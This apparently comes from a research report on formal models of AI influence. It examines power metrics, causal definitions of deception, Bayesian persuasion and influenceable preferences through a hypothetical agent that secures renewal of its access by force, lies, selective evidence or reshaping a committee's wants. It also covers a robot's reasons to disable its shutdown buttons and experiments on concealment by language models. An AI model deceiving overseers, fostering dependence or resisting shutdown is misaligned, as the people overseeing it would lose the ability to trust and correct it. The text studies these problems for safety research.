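G is the person's goal, ξ (xi) is the sequence of states that follows, and H is the observer's uncertainty in bits. With two equally likely goals, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the sequence always reveals the goal, no uncertainty remains and revelation is 1 bit. If the sequence is the same for both goals, revelation is 0.

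### The four measures applied to the committee

To apply the human measures, this example treats the committee as one person with two possible goals, finishing the project (which requires renewal) and saving money (which requires ending access). An observer considers the two equally likely. The states record only whether the agent keeps its access, ζ is 2, and there is no discounting. The human measures describe the committee's position just before the vote, while POWER describes the agent's position after renewal. The table is an illustration made for this report, and its figures do not appear in any of the papers.

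| How the agent got its renewal | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agreement | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deception that always works | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deception that works 90% of the time | 0.8 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.052 |
| Changed preferences | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent has changed the passwords, nothing the committee does affects whether the agent keeps its access, so empowerment is 0. A committee that wants to finish the project gets what it wants anyway, but one that wants to save money cannot. Individual power is therefore log₂(1² + 0²), which is also 0. Revelation is 0 because the outcome is the same for both kinds of committee.

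A committee that has heard the truth can get either result by voting for it. It scores 1 bit on each human measure because it can produce two results, can attain either goal, and shows by its decision which goal it had.

The false report leaves empowerment at 1 because the vote still decides the matter. But a committee that wants to save money now believes that renewal is free and votes for it. Its chance of saving money is 0, so individual power and revelation both fall to 0, as they do under force.

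If the lie fails one time in ten, a committee that wants to save money has a 0.1 chance of doing so. Individual power is then log₂(1² + 0.1²) = log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits. Revelation is higher, at 0.052 bits. An observer who sees access end knows that the committee wanted to save money, but this happens only 5% of the time, and renewed access is weak evidence that the committee wanted to finish.

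These low scores depend on modeling the committee as deceived. If the model assumes that the members always vote for what serves their goals, both chances are 1, and the false report gets the same maximum score as the truthful one. The formulas can take the deception into account. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), separates a person's own estimate of their chances, which guides what they do, from the system's estimate of their actual chances, which determines the score. A deceived committee would think its chances were high when the system's estimate was low.

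But the measure registers deception only if someone has included it in the model, and if the agent calculates the score itself, how much a lie lowers that score depends on the agent's own model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. An agent that overestimated how well committees check figures would give its false report a good score.

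Revelation can also be 0 when nobody has done anything wrong, so a value of 0 does not establish deception. If renewal really were free, committees with either goal would vote for it, and the result would not show which goal they had. Individual power would still be 1 bit, since renewal would satisfy both goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also divide the observer's remaining uncertainty into two parts. Under force, committees with different goals vote differently but get the same result, so the whole bit of uncertainty is what the paper calls policy-trajectory ambiguity. Under deception, committees with different goals vote alike, and the whole bit is goal-policy aliasing. An investigator who had modelled both the votes and the results could therefore tell whether the agent was overriding decisions or corrupting them. But the free renewal also produces aliasing, so the investigator would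 still have to check whether the report was true.

### Why changed preferences score like honest agreement

Suppose that over several months the agent has made the members want to finish the project, when they would otherwise have wanted to save money. At the time of the vote, they could still end its access if they wanted to. Their chance of attaining each goal, if they had it, is 1. The measures of human power all give 1 bit, the same as for the committee that heard the truth.

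Fostered reliance, as in the version where the agent left no notes, combines such a change in wants with a trap. Individual power can register the trap. Suppose ending access would now save money only half the time, because the cost of replacing the agent often cancels the savings. Individual power is then log₂(1² + 0.5²), or about 0.32 bits. Empowerment and revelation stay at 1, because the members can still end access and doing so would still show what they wanted. Individual power thus detects some of what the exit test detects, but the change in the members' wants does not affect it.

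The more basic reason POWER doesn't capture the difference is that its model contains only one agent. The committee is part of the environment's rules for which state follows each action. A lie to the committee and a change to a password are both actions that lead to renewal. POWER does show that the ability to take such actions is valuable. If the committee is equally likely to have either goal, an agent that can only report truthfully has POWER of 0.65 before the vote, halfway between 0.8 and 0.5. An agent that can get its access renewed whatever the committee wants has at least 0.8, regardless of whether it would use force, deceive the members or change what they want.

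The human measures give people a separate place in the model, but they are about possible goals. They cover what would happen if the committee wanted to finish and what would happen if it wanted to save. They have no term for how the committee came to want either, so they can't register the shaping of desires, which Lukes described as the third dimension of power.

Heitzig and Potham deliberately left people's actual goals out of their measure of individual power. People's goals change, and observers can't reliably work out what they are, so a system that relied on its estimates of them would often be wrong. A system scored on whether people got what they wanted could also raise its score by getting them to want something easy. Individual power doesn't reward this, because it sums over every possible goal and stays the same when a person switches goals. For the same reason, it doesn't penalize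 changing what people want, so an agent that had some other reason to do so, such as keeping its access, would lose nothing on this measure.

One possible repair is a middle course that Heitzig and Potham suggest, in which the system learns about people's actual goals and gives those goals more weight in the sum. But once an agent had shaped what the committee wants, nearly all the weight would fall on finishing the project. The committee would then score as well under force as under honest agreement, since force also gets the project finished.

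Goal revelation has a related difficulty. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the observer's initial beliefs about the goal do not depend on what the AI system does, and the table's value of 1 bit relies on this assumption. If the observer instead started from the goals that committees have after the agent has influenced them, revelation would fall to 0, because the observer would have nothing left to learn. It would also be 0 for committees that had always wanted to finish, without the agent's influence.

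Starting the calculation earlier would help an investigator see that the members changed their minds, but it wouldn't show whether the agent gave them good reasons. Suppose the calculation begins in the first month and the goal is whatever the members wanted then. Members who began by wanting to save money and ended up renewing would have had no chance of attaining their original goal, so their individual power would drop to 0. It would drop to 0 even if truthful evidence had convinced them that the project was worth more than the savings. To distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, a formal theory has to represent why the agent acted as it did and how its actions affected the members, as causal definitions of deception try to do.

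### How the measures constrain one another

Individual power, revelation and empowerment can differ greatly, but not in every direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from guessing people's goals from what happens. If people usually attain whatever they pursue, an observer who guesses that they wanted what they got will usually be right, so outcomes carry information about goals. Fano's inequality converts the observer's success rate into a minimum number of bits of that information. For two goals, the floor is 1 − h(1 − 2^I / 2), where I is individual power and h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. The floor is 1 bit when I = 1 and 0 bits when I = 0.

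Directed information measures the influence that people's behaviour actually has on events. It is at least as large as revelation, because people's goals affect events only through what they do. It can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum influence across all the ways people could behave, including the way they actually do.

When the lie works 90% of the time, the four figures are about 0.00007, 0.052, 0.286 and 1. Most of the 0.286 bits comes from chance, in whether the members happen to see through the report, and less than a fifth comes from their goals. The lower limit applies to the floor, not to individual power itself, which can exceed revelation. If the lie worked only half the time, for example, individual power would be about 0.32 bits and revelation about 0.31.

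According to the paper, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the derivations and drafted the text under the direction of one of the authors. The proofs are short and rest on standard results in information theory, so a reader can check them. They also require idealised conditions. The floor assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals at once and that all goals are equally likely at the start. Everyone must also be able to see the full state of the world, which is rarely true of someone an AI system is deceiving.

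High individual power guarantees high revelation, and high revelation guarantees high empowerment, but neither guarantee holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with two examples, a toggle board and a scrambled interface.

In the first, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. A board nearby has seven switches that do not affect the rooms. An AI assistant can make the switches work and block the doors, or make the doors work and freeze the switches. With working switches, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With working doors, there are only 13 histories (entering one of four rooms at one of three steps, or never entering), or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches, and the person could never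 enter a room. Revelation is 0 with the switches and 2 bits with the doors.

The committee could suffer in the same way if the agent changed the passwords but gave the members detailed control over the format of its reports. Including the minutes in the model could also be misleading. If the model's states recorded how the members voted as well as whether access continued, force would give 1 bit of empowerment and 1 bit of revelation, because the members could still vote either way and their votes would show what they wanted. Individual power would stay at 0, since their votes would still not help them save money.

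In the scrambled interface example, a person tries for one of two goals. When the interface works properly, he succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise reaches a failure that looks the same for both goals. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If the connections are swapped, trying for either goal produces the result meant for the other. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what he wants. Similarly, if a restaurant brought beef to everyone who ordered fish and fish to everyone who ordered beef, an observer who knew this could tell from the plates what each person had ordered. A system that maximised revelation would have no reason to prefer the working interface.

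The measures also rank states differently in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which a person had eight actions and five possible goals. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. But the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in only 57.8% of environments, and the state with the highest revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. These environments had no useless switches or swapped connections, which made the measures more likely to match. An engineer could not safely replace individual power with whichever measure was easiest to compute.

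A second lower limit on revelation may be more useful for monitoring systems already in use, because an investigator can estimate it from records. It compares how often people attain the goal they were pursuing with how often the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random. With honest agreement, every committee gets what it wanted, compared with 50% by chance, and the limit is 1 bit. With the lie that works 90% of the time, the half of committees that wanted to finish all get what they wanted, but only a tenth of the others do. The overall success rate is 55%, again compared with 50% by chance, and the limit is only about 0.007 bits.

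That gap is large enough to reveal a widespread lie, if somebody records what each committee was really trying to do. It would not reveal an agent that had changed what the committees wanted, since the records would show that nearly every committee got what it asked for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the figure only to monitor a system and not to train it, because a system rewarded for a good figure would learn to corrupt the measurement.

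### Individual power as a goal for AI systems

Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems should try to increase people's power, measured by a score that combines the power of everyone a system affects, now and in the future. Combining matters because helping one person can weaken another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint by Yang and colleagues in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of computer-generated environments. Heitzig and Potham's score therefore gives most weight to those with least power. Under one setting of the score, if two people each have a single either-or choice, no gain in power for one can make up for taking away the other's choice.

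The objective has good consequences in simple cases. For example, a system would sometimes ask people to confirm an irreversible order in case they had made a mistake. But Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it might also lead a system to give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would make the people who held them less able to attain their goals.

Suppose several villages share a well that will run dry unless they all hold back, and each will hold back only if it expects the others to. If they distrust one another, accurate predictions will lead them all to take too much. An AI system could falsely tell each village that the others had already cut their use. They would then all cut back, the well would last, and the lie would raise the score because everyone would be able to do more with their lives.

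Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's combined power. This is close to Bernays's argument that a worthy goal can justify getting people to agree without understanding, and the same reply applies. The villages have more water, but they did not genuinely consent to the arrangement and might well abandon it if they found out. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham say a system would likely "not disempower humans (by definition)". That is true only of power as the formula defines it, which doesn't include a right to the truth.

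The proposed remedy is to penalise the system for any gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the system's own model predicts. The lie about the well would then lower the score, and the system would have a reason to share its predictions. But the penalty covers only beliefs about what other people will do, so it would not apply to the committee's agent, whose false report was about the cost of renewal. It also treats the system's model as the standard of truth, so if the model is wrong, the system could be penalised when people's beliefs are correct.

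As a separate remedy for dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if there were a small chance at every step that it would stop working. Suppose the committee's agent leaves good notes and then fails. The members can hire a replacement and finish the project, or stop and save the money, so they have 1 bit of individual power. Without notes, they can only stop, so they have 0 bits. An agent that planned for its own possible failure would therefore have a reason to write the notes. In a stronger version, the system assumes that it might become corrupted and start trying to minimise human power. It would then rate any plan that left people at its mercy as dangerous.

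This remedy addresses the trap in fostered reliance, which individual power already partly registers, by making the system consider what would happen without it. Its effect depends on the assumed chance of failure. If that chance is very small, a large enough convenience today could outweigh the risk of leaving people stranded later. The remedy also doesn't address changed wants, because the members' individual power after a failure doesn't depend on whether they still want the project.

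Neither remedy has experimental support yet. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham did test the basic objective in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but the robot had no way to lie to the human or make itself indispensable.

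Dependence matters especially for this objective because it affects whether a system will let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases, it would disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help. It would usually leave the pause button working, but not if people were likely to press it or relied heavily on the robot. In one calculation, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. Unless the destroy button was very unlikely to be used, the robot left the pause button enabled only if the person had less than about a one in eleven chance of pressing it at any step.

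For the committee, ending the agent's access is much like pressing the destroy button. An agent that faithfully maximised the members' individual power might therefore refuse to let them do so, because they would be worse off without it. The more they relied on it, the stronger its reason to refuse would be. Notes and a trained deputy would weaken that reason by narrowing the gap between what the members can do with the agent and without it.

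## Formal models of deception, selective evidence and changed preferences

Measures of power capture how much people can do, but not how an agent influences what they do. Other formal models describe that influence. Causal diagrams trace the route from an agent's action to a person's decision. The economic theory of persuasion analyzes which evidence an interested party would choose to produce. Newer models allow a person's preferences to change. These models can distinguish between some of the committee's four stories that measures of power treat as the same, but they require knowledge that an investigator seldom has.

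### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision and its consequences. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) builds it from three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it is trying to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses.

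For the false report, the main chain is:

true cost → report → members' belief about the cost → vote → access

The report is the agent's decision, and continued access is its utility. The members' preferences also affect the vote, so they have their own node with an arrow into the vote.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable, such as the members' belief, if controlling that variable is a way of getting more utility. Everitt and colleagues define this with a thought experiment. Take the agent's best policy, and change only the variable, giving it the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy, the change alters the utility the agent can expect:

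E(U with X as it would be under d) ≠ E(U)

Suppose renewal is expensive, the members want to save money, and access is worth 1 to the agent. The agent's best policy is to report that renewal is free. The members believe it and renew, so the agent gets 1. If the report stayed the same but the members held the belief they would have formed from a truthful one, they would end the agent's access and it would get 0. The agent therefore has a control incentive on their belief. If the members would have renewed at any price, correcting their belief would change nothing, and the agent would have no such incentive.

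Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram's arrows alone show whether it allows a control incentive on a variable. It does exactly when a path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. The path through the members' belief meets this condition. Changing the passwords takes a different path, straight from the agent's decision to access, so the diagram separates force from influence. The diagram can also represent a slow change in what the members want, with an arrow leading to it from the agent's conduct.

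But the truthful report takes the same path as the false one. An honest agent with a worthwhile project also keeps its access by changing what the members believe, as any good teacher or lawyer does. A control incentive therefore shows that an agent can gain from influencing people, but not whether it would do so honestly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows can't show the relative strength of incentives, and that someone must first know what the arrows are.

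The definition can also miss an agent that lies. If the agent could get its access just as easily by changing the passwords, lying would be only one of its optimal policies. Changing the passwords works whatever the members believe, so the agent has no control incentive on their belief, even if it chooses to lie.

The diagrams are more useful for design. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It has an incentive to change users' opinions, perhaps because emotional users click more predictably. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions does not increase its reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions, without picking up the effects of earlier posts.

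*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops this approach for "delicate state", its term for the parts of a person's condition, such as beliefs and moods, that designers don't want an agent to have a reason to control. An agent without such a reason could still affect them, for example by accidentally misleading the members.

### Deception as a cause of false belief

A formal model needs a definition of deception to tell a false report from a truthful one. Ward and colleagues proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using causal diagrams with more than one agent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023): one party deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the deceiver does not believe the claim.

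The definition can be applied to machines because it defines both belief and intention in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. An agent intends an outcome if it chose one policy over another in order to get that outcome, so it would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

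For the committee, the claim is that renewal is free, and an investigator could check the definition as follows.

1. The claim is false, because the accounts show a large bill.
2. The members believe it. They vote as they would if they had seen proof that renewal was free, and they would have voted the other way if they had seen the bill.
3. The agent doesn't believe it. If it reports "free" whatever the accounts show, then its conduct does not depend on whether the claim is true, as belief would require.
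4. The agent intends the vote. If renewal were certain whatever the report contained, the agent would be just as willing to report the true cost.

All the conditions hold, so the agent deceived the members. A misprint would not meet the last condition, because it would appear in the report even if renewal were certain.

The definition gives a stranger result for members who wanted above all to finish the project. Because they would have renewed after seeing the bill, it implies that they don't believe renewal is free, even if they would all say it is. The agent has therefore lied to them but, under this definition, has not deceived them about the cost. That result is consistent with the disclosure test, which their consent passes.

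The third step also applies to an agent that reported "free" without looking at the accounts, because such reports win renewals. The agent deceives the members even though it has no belief about the cost. This result seems right, and it is close to Klenk's idea of manipulation as carelessness about reasons.

The definition does not require a false statement. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites work in which language models used literally accurate phrasing to shift how people would interpret legislation. However, the definition does not cover fostered reliance as long as the members have no false beliefs about that reliance.

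Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks every possible situation in a game for deception. They used it as a shield during training, so the agent could adopt a better strategy only if the strategy passed the check. They compared this with cutting the causal path from the agent's action to the other player's decision, so the agent learned as if it could not influence anyone.

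In one game, a player who is strong nine times in ten can defend or retreat, and an opponent who can't see its strength decides whether to attack. Without a safeguard, a weak player learned to defend to look strong. With either safeguard, it learned to retreat. In the other game, the player could score by helping someone guess a number, but could sometimes score more by misleading them. The shielded player learned to help honestly, whereas the player with the severed path learned nothing, because influencing the other person was its only way to score. An agent cut off from the committee's vote in this way would likewise have no reason to write either a misleading report or a useful one.

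These games are tiny and differ from a real committee in three ways. The opponent's strategy was fixed, the program could list every situation, and the researchers supplied a safe strategy to start from.

### Testing for intention in language models

Researchers can test part of the definition without a complete model of the agent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) starts from a machine that outputs a plan based on two coin tosses. One toss determines whether the plan includes trading on inside information, and the other determines whether it includes admitting this. A quarter of the time, the plan is to trade and keep quiet. That output looks deceitful, but the machine did not select silence for its effect on anyone.

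Language models also choose their words partly at random. Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a factual record and a yes-or-no question about it. The models sometimes gave the false answer even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one in five answers was false. A single false report from the committee's agent is therefore weak evidence about why the agent produced it.

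A more informative experiment varied what the recipient knew. The model played a trading system that had acted on a secret tip and had to answer a question about it for a manager. In one version the manager already knew about the tip, so concealing it could not mislead her. The preference for concealment, measured from the probabilities the models gave each answer, was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when she did not know. The effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was worded positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was worded negatively.

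This is good evidence that a recipient's ignorance can affect whether a model conceals something, though it comes from one researcher's preprint and two fairly small models. It doesn't show that the concealment served a goal, because telling a model that its objective was to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealing the tip would forfeit the gains. Shkolnikov treats that comparison as exploratory because some of its checks failed. He also argues that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective is a model's own, because the objective might have come from the prompt or the training data.

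The committee could borrow the method by asking the agent for two reports, one addressed to members who have seen the accounts and one to members who have not. If the agent repeatedly understated the cost only to members who had not seen the accounts, that would be evidence that their ignorance caused the understatement.

### Persuasion with nothing but true evidence

An agent can also change a person's decision by choosing which facts to discover. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this can influence a perfectly rational person. "Bayesian" means that she updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

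Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, the point at which she is indifferent. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

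If he runs no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs one that reveals the truth every time, she convicts 30%. But he can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence | Total |
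|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 60 defendants whose result points to guilt, 30 are guilty, so the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5 and the judge convicts. When the result points to innocence, the defendant is certainly innocent and the judge acquits. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

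The prosecutor can't get convictions in more than 60% of cases. A rational person's beliefs after seeing evidence must average out to her belief beforehand, because she would otherwise know in advance which way the evidence was going to move her. Here the average must be 0.3. The judge convicts only if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, so the share of convictions times 0.5 can be at most 0.3. The prosecutor reaches this limit by leaving the judge only just persuaded when she convicts, and certain of innocence when she acquits. If she still suspected some of the defendants she acquitted, he could have used that suspicion to get more convictions.

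The prosecutor's investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 who are innocent. With it, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty people and correctly acquits 40 innocent people, so she is still right about 70. A fully revealing investigation would have made her right about all 100.

The committee's agent could do the same. Suppose the members think there is a 30% chance that the project is worth its cost, and will renew it if their estimate reaches 50%. The agent designs a pilot study that every worthwhile project passes, along with three in seven of the rest. The agent reports the result truthfully, and the committee renews the project 60% of the time.

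The result requires the prosecutor to commit to an investigation before he knows how it will turn out, and he can't distort or hide what it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings, such as drug trials whose designs companies must register in advance. They also show that the prosecutor could do no better without commitment, so 60% is an upper limit for any prosecutor, honest or not, facing a judge who understands his strategy.

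Researchers have begun to apply the theory to language models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses it to evaluate them. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) drops the prior commitment and has the persuader explain in conversation how its evidence relates to the truth. A listener would still need a way to check that explanation.

### Whether selective evidence is manipulation

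On most of the philosophical accounts, the prosecutor doesn't manipulate the judge. He hides nothing from her, so his influence isn't manipulation on the hidden-influence view. Her beliefs are exactly as strong as the evidence warrants, which satisfies Noggle's standard for belief, and she reflects on the case as fully as anyone could. Kamenica (2019) lists this kind of persuasion alongside two other ways of influencing people: changing their incentives, including by threatening them, and making an outcome easier to achieve. This resembles the older divisions of power, but here persuasion covers only information given to people who understand how it was generated.

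Klenk's account, by contrast, counts the prosecutor as manipulative, because he chose his investigation for the convictions it would produce, without caring whether it showed the judge good reasons to convict. The causal definition of deception, applied literally, goes further and implies that he deceives the judge in the 30 cases where she convicts an innocent person. In those cases she acts as though she had observed guilt, and would have acquitted if she had observed innocence. She therefore counts as falsely believing that the defendant is guilty, although she would say that the chances were even. The prosecutor doesn't count as believing in the defendant's guilt, because he wants a conviction whatever the truth is. He also counts as causing the judge's belief intentionally, because he would have been willing to run a fully revealing investigation if conviction were certain anyway.

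It seems wrong to call someone deceived when she knows the odds exactly, but the definition does so because it treats belief as all or nothing. The same problem arises in the game with the weak player, where the opponent knows that nine players in ten are strong and rationally declines to attack.

The judge is better described as badly served but not manipulated. She could reasonably refuse to endorse a process in which the prosecutor alone decides what anyone finds out. That control over evidence is closer to Lukes's second dimension of power, keeping matters off the agenda, than to trickery. The remedy is to let her order her own tests.

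This verdict depends on the judge knowing how the investigation works. If she took every result at face value, the prosecutor could run an investigation that always pointed to guilt, and she would convict everybody. Committee members are often more like this trusting judge than the rational one. They may see the pilot study's result without learning how many unworthy projects would have passed the same study, or whether the agent tried nine other studies first. If the agent hides these facts, it is no longer only selecting evidence but deceiving the committee in the ordinary sense.

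### Preferences that the agent can change

Deception and selective evidence both affect what people believe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models changes in what people want by extending the Markov decision process that Turner and colleagues used. It adds a variable, θ (theta), for the person's state of mind, which can change over time and which the AI system can influence. The same event can then get a different score depending on which value of θ is used to score it.

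Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system stops showing him the theories, his original preferences return. No policy is best by both of Bob's standards, so the system's designer has to choose which one to use.

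The committee faces the same choice. Suppose the members want to save money and would score each quarter of renewed access at −1. If the agent spends the first quarter changing what they want, they will score every later quarter at +1. Leaving their wants alone and losing access scores 0. Over four quarters, the results are:

| Whose preferences count | Score for changing the members' wants | Agent's best course |
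|---|---|---|
| The original members' | −4 | Leave their wants alone |
| The members' in each quarter | −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +2 | Change their wants |
| The final members' | +4 | Change their wants |

When an agent is scored by the preferences people hold at each moment, later satisfaction outweighs early objections if the agent plans far enough ahead. This can happen even though the scoring seems fair because people judge each period as they live through it. Carroll and colleagues prove that it happens in a broad class of cases with two possible sets of preferences, whenever the later set can deliver a higher average score over the long run. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

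Scoring by final preferences is worse, because the original members' objections don't count at all. Carroll and colleagues liken this method to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. They judge each answer after it has influenced them, so a model can earn reward by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

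Scoring by original preferences protects the committee in this example, but it creates a problem that Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If the members had started out wanting to finish the project for bad reasons, the agent would have a reason to keep them from changing their minds. This objective does not always prevent influence, either. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. A system serving his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would be miserable.

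Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign, but it may serve clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later. A system that plans further ahead avoids clickbait but can carry out a slow campaign.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This would protect Bob, but only by making the system do nothing. It would also stop the committee's agent from presenting truthful evidence that led to renewal, if the members originally preferred ending access to renewing it.

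The mathematics can't settle which influence is acceptable, because the model represents a change in preferences but not whether it came about through good reasons. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a case where the influence seems desirable. If the system offered Bob piano lessons that he dreaded at first and came to love, many people would want it to keep offering them.

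### Measuring and limiting the shift

One response is to measure how much a system has changed people's preferences and limit that change. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone's preferences if they develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a similar comparison to set a budget, which caps both the total divergence from a baseline and the size of any single step. When preferences cannot be observed directly, it compares the choices people would make in a fixed situation.

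An agent that made the members slightly keener on renewal every month could stay under the cap on single steps, but would eventually reach the cap on the total. The weakness of a budget is that it also limits honest influence. A truthful report that the project will pay for itself twice over might move the members further in one afternoon than months of subtle pressure.

The baseline is also open to dispute. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that the absence of a recommender system could mean a random feed, a feed in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. For the committee, the baseline might be no agent, a rival agent, or the same agent with good notes, and each gives a different figure for how far the members have moved. The course people would take without interference is not necessarily good either, since they can become more prejudiced or polarised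 on their own.

Newer work focuses more on what kind of change has taken place. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which AI systems should follow, from illegitimate ones, which they might ignore, and concludes that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Kanwal and Tran's argument that alignment is a matter of regulating how AI systems influence the development of human preferences. Neither idea gives the committee a way to measure whether it has learned something or been manipulated.

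### What an outside observer lacks

All of these models assume facts that are easy to write into a diagram and hard to find out about a real committee.

| Model | What it needs to know about the agent | What it needs to know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Control incentives | What it is trying to maximise, and what its actions can affect | What their decision depends on |
| Causal deception | What it would have done if the outcome were certain | What they would have done if they had seen the truth |
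| Bayesian persuasion | Which investigations it could have run | What they believed beforehand, and how much evidence would change their decision |
| Influenceable preferences | Whose satisfaction it is serving, and how far ahead it plans | What they would have come to want without it |

An observer usually has the reports, the votes and perhaps the members' own explanations. Most of the missing facts concern what would have happened otherwise. Investigators can recover some of these facts about the agent by running it again with a different reward or a better-informed reader, but they cannot rerun the committee's year.

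The four dimensions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which are incentive, intent, covertness and harm, show where these gaps matter.

A system has an incentive to manipulate people if doing so increases its reward in training. The developer may be able to tell this from the training set-up, but outsiders often can't see it. Even full knowledge of the reward would not rule out manipulation, because a model can also learn manipulative habits by imitating human writing that contains them. An incentive also doesn't prove that a system manipulates people, since it may never have learned to act on that incentive.

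In the paper, intent means that the system did something like reasoning or planning about how its behaviour would serve an objective. Most of the formal definitions it reviews require the system's own model of the world and a statement of what it values. In a language model, both are hard to find among billions of parameters, if they exist in a recognisable form at all. But if the definition left out intent, accidents would count as manipulation.

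Covertness concerns what the person didn't know, but asking them is an unreliable way to find out. People may misunderstand how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Covertness also raises Sunstein's question of how much must be disclosed. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that the fact that a machine produced the message might also need to be disclosed. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, considers deniability alongside intention and incentive, which shifts the focus from what the target noticed to what the manipulator could plausibly deny.

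Judging harm means comparing how the person fared with how they would otherwise have fared, so the dispute over baselines applies here too. It also means judging what is good for them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests avoiding part of this judgement by asking people in advance how they would like a system to affect them. A social media company could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The company might dislike the answers and so have a reason to ignore them. A committee has less of a conflict of interest. Before the agent started work, the committee could have recorded how dependent on the agent its members were willing to become. An investigator could then have compared the missing notes with that record, which would have been more reliable than the members' current opinion.

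## Laboratory experiments on how persuasive AI is

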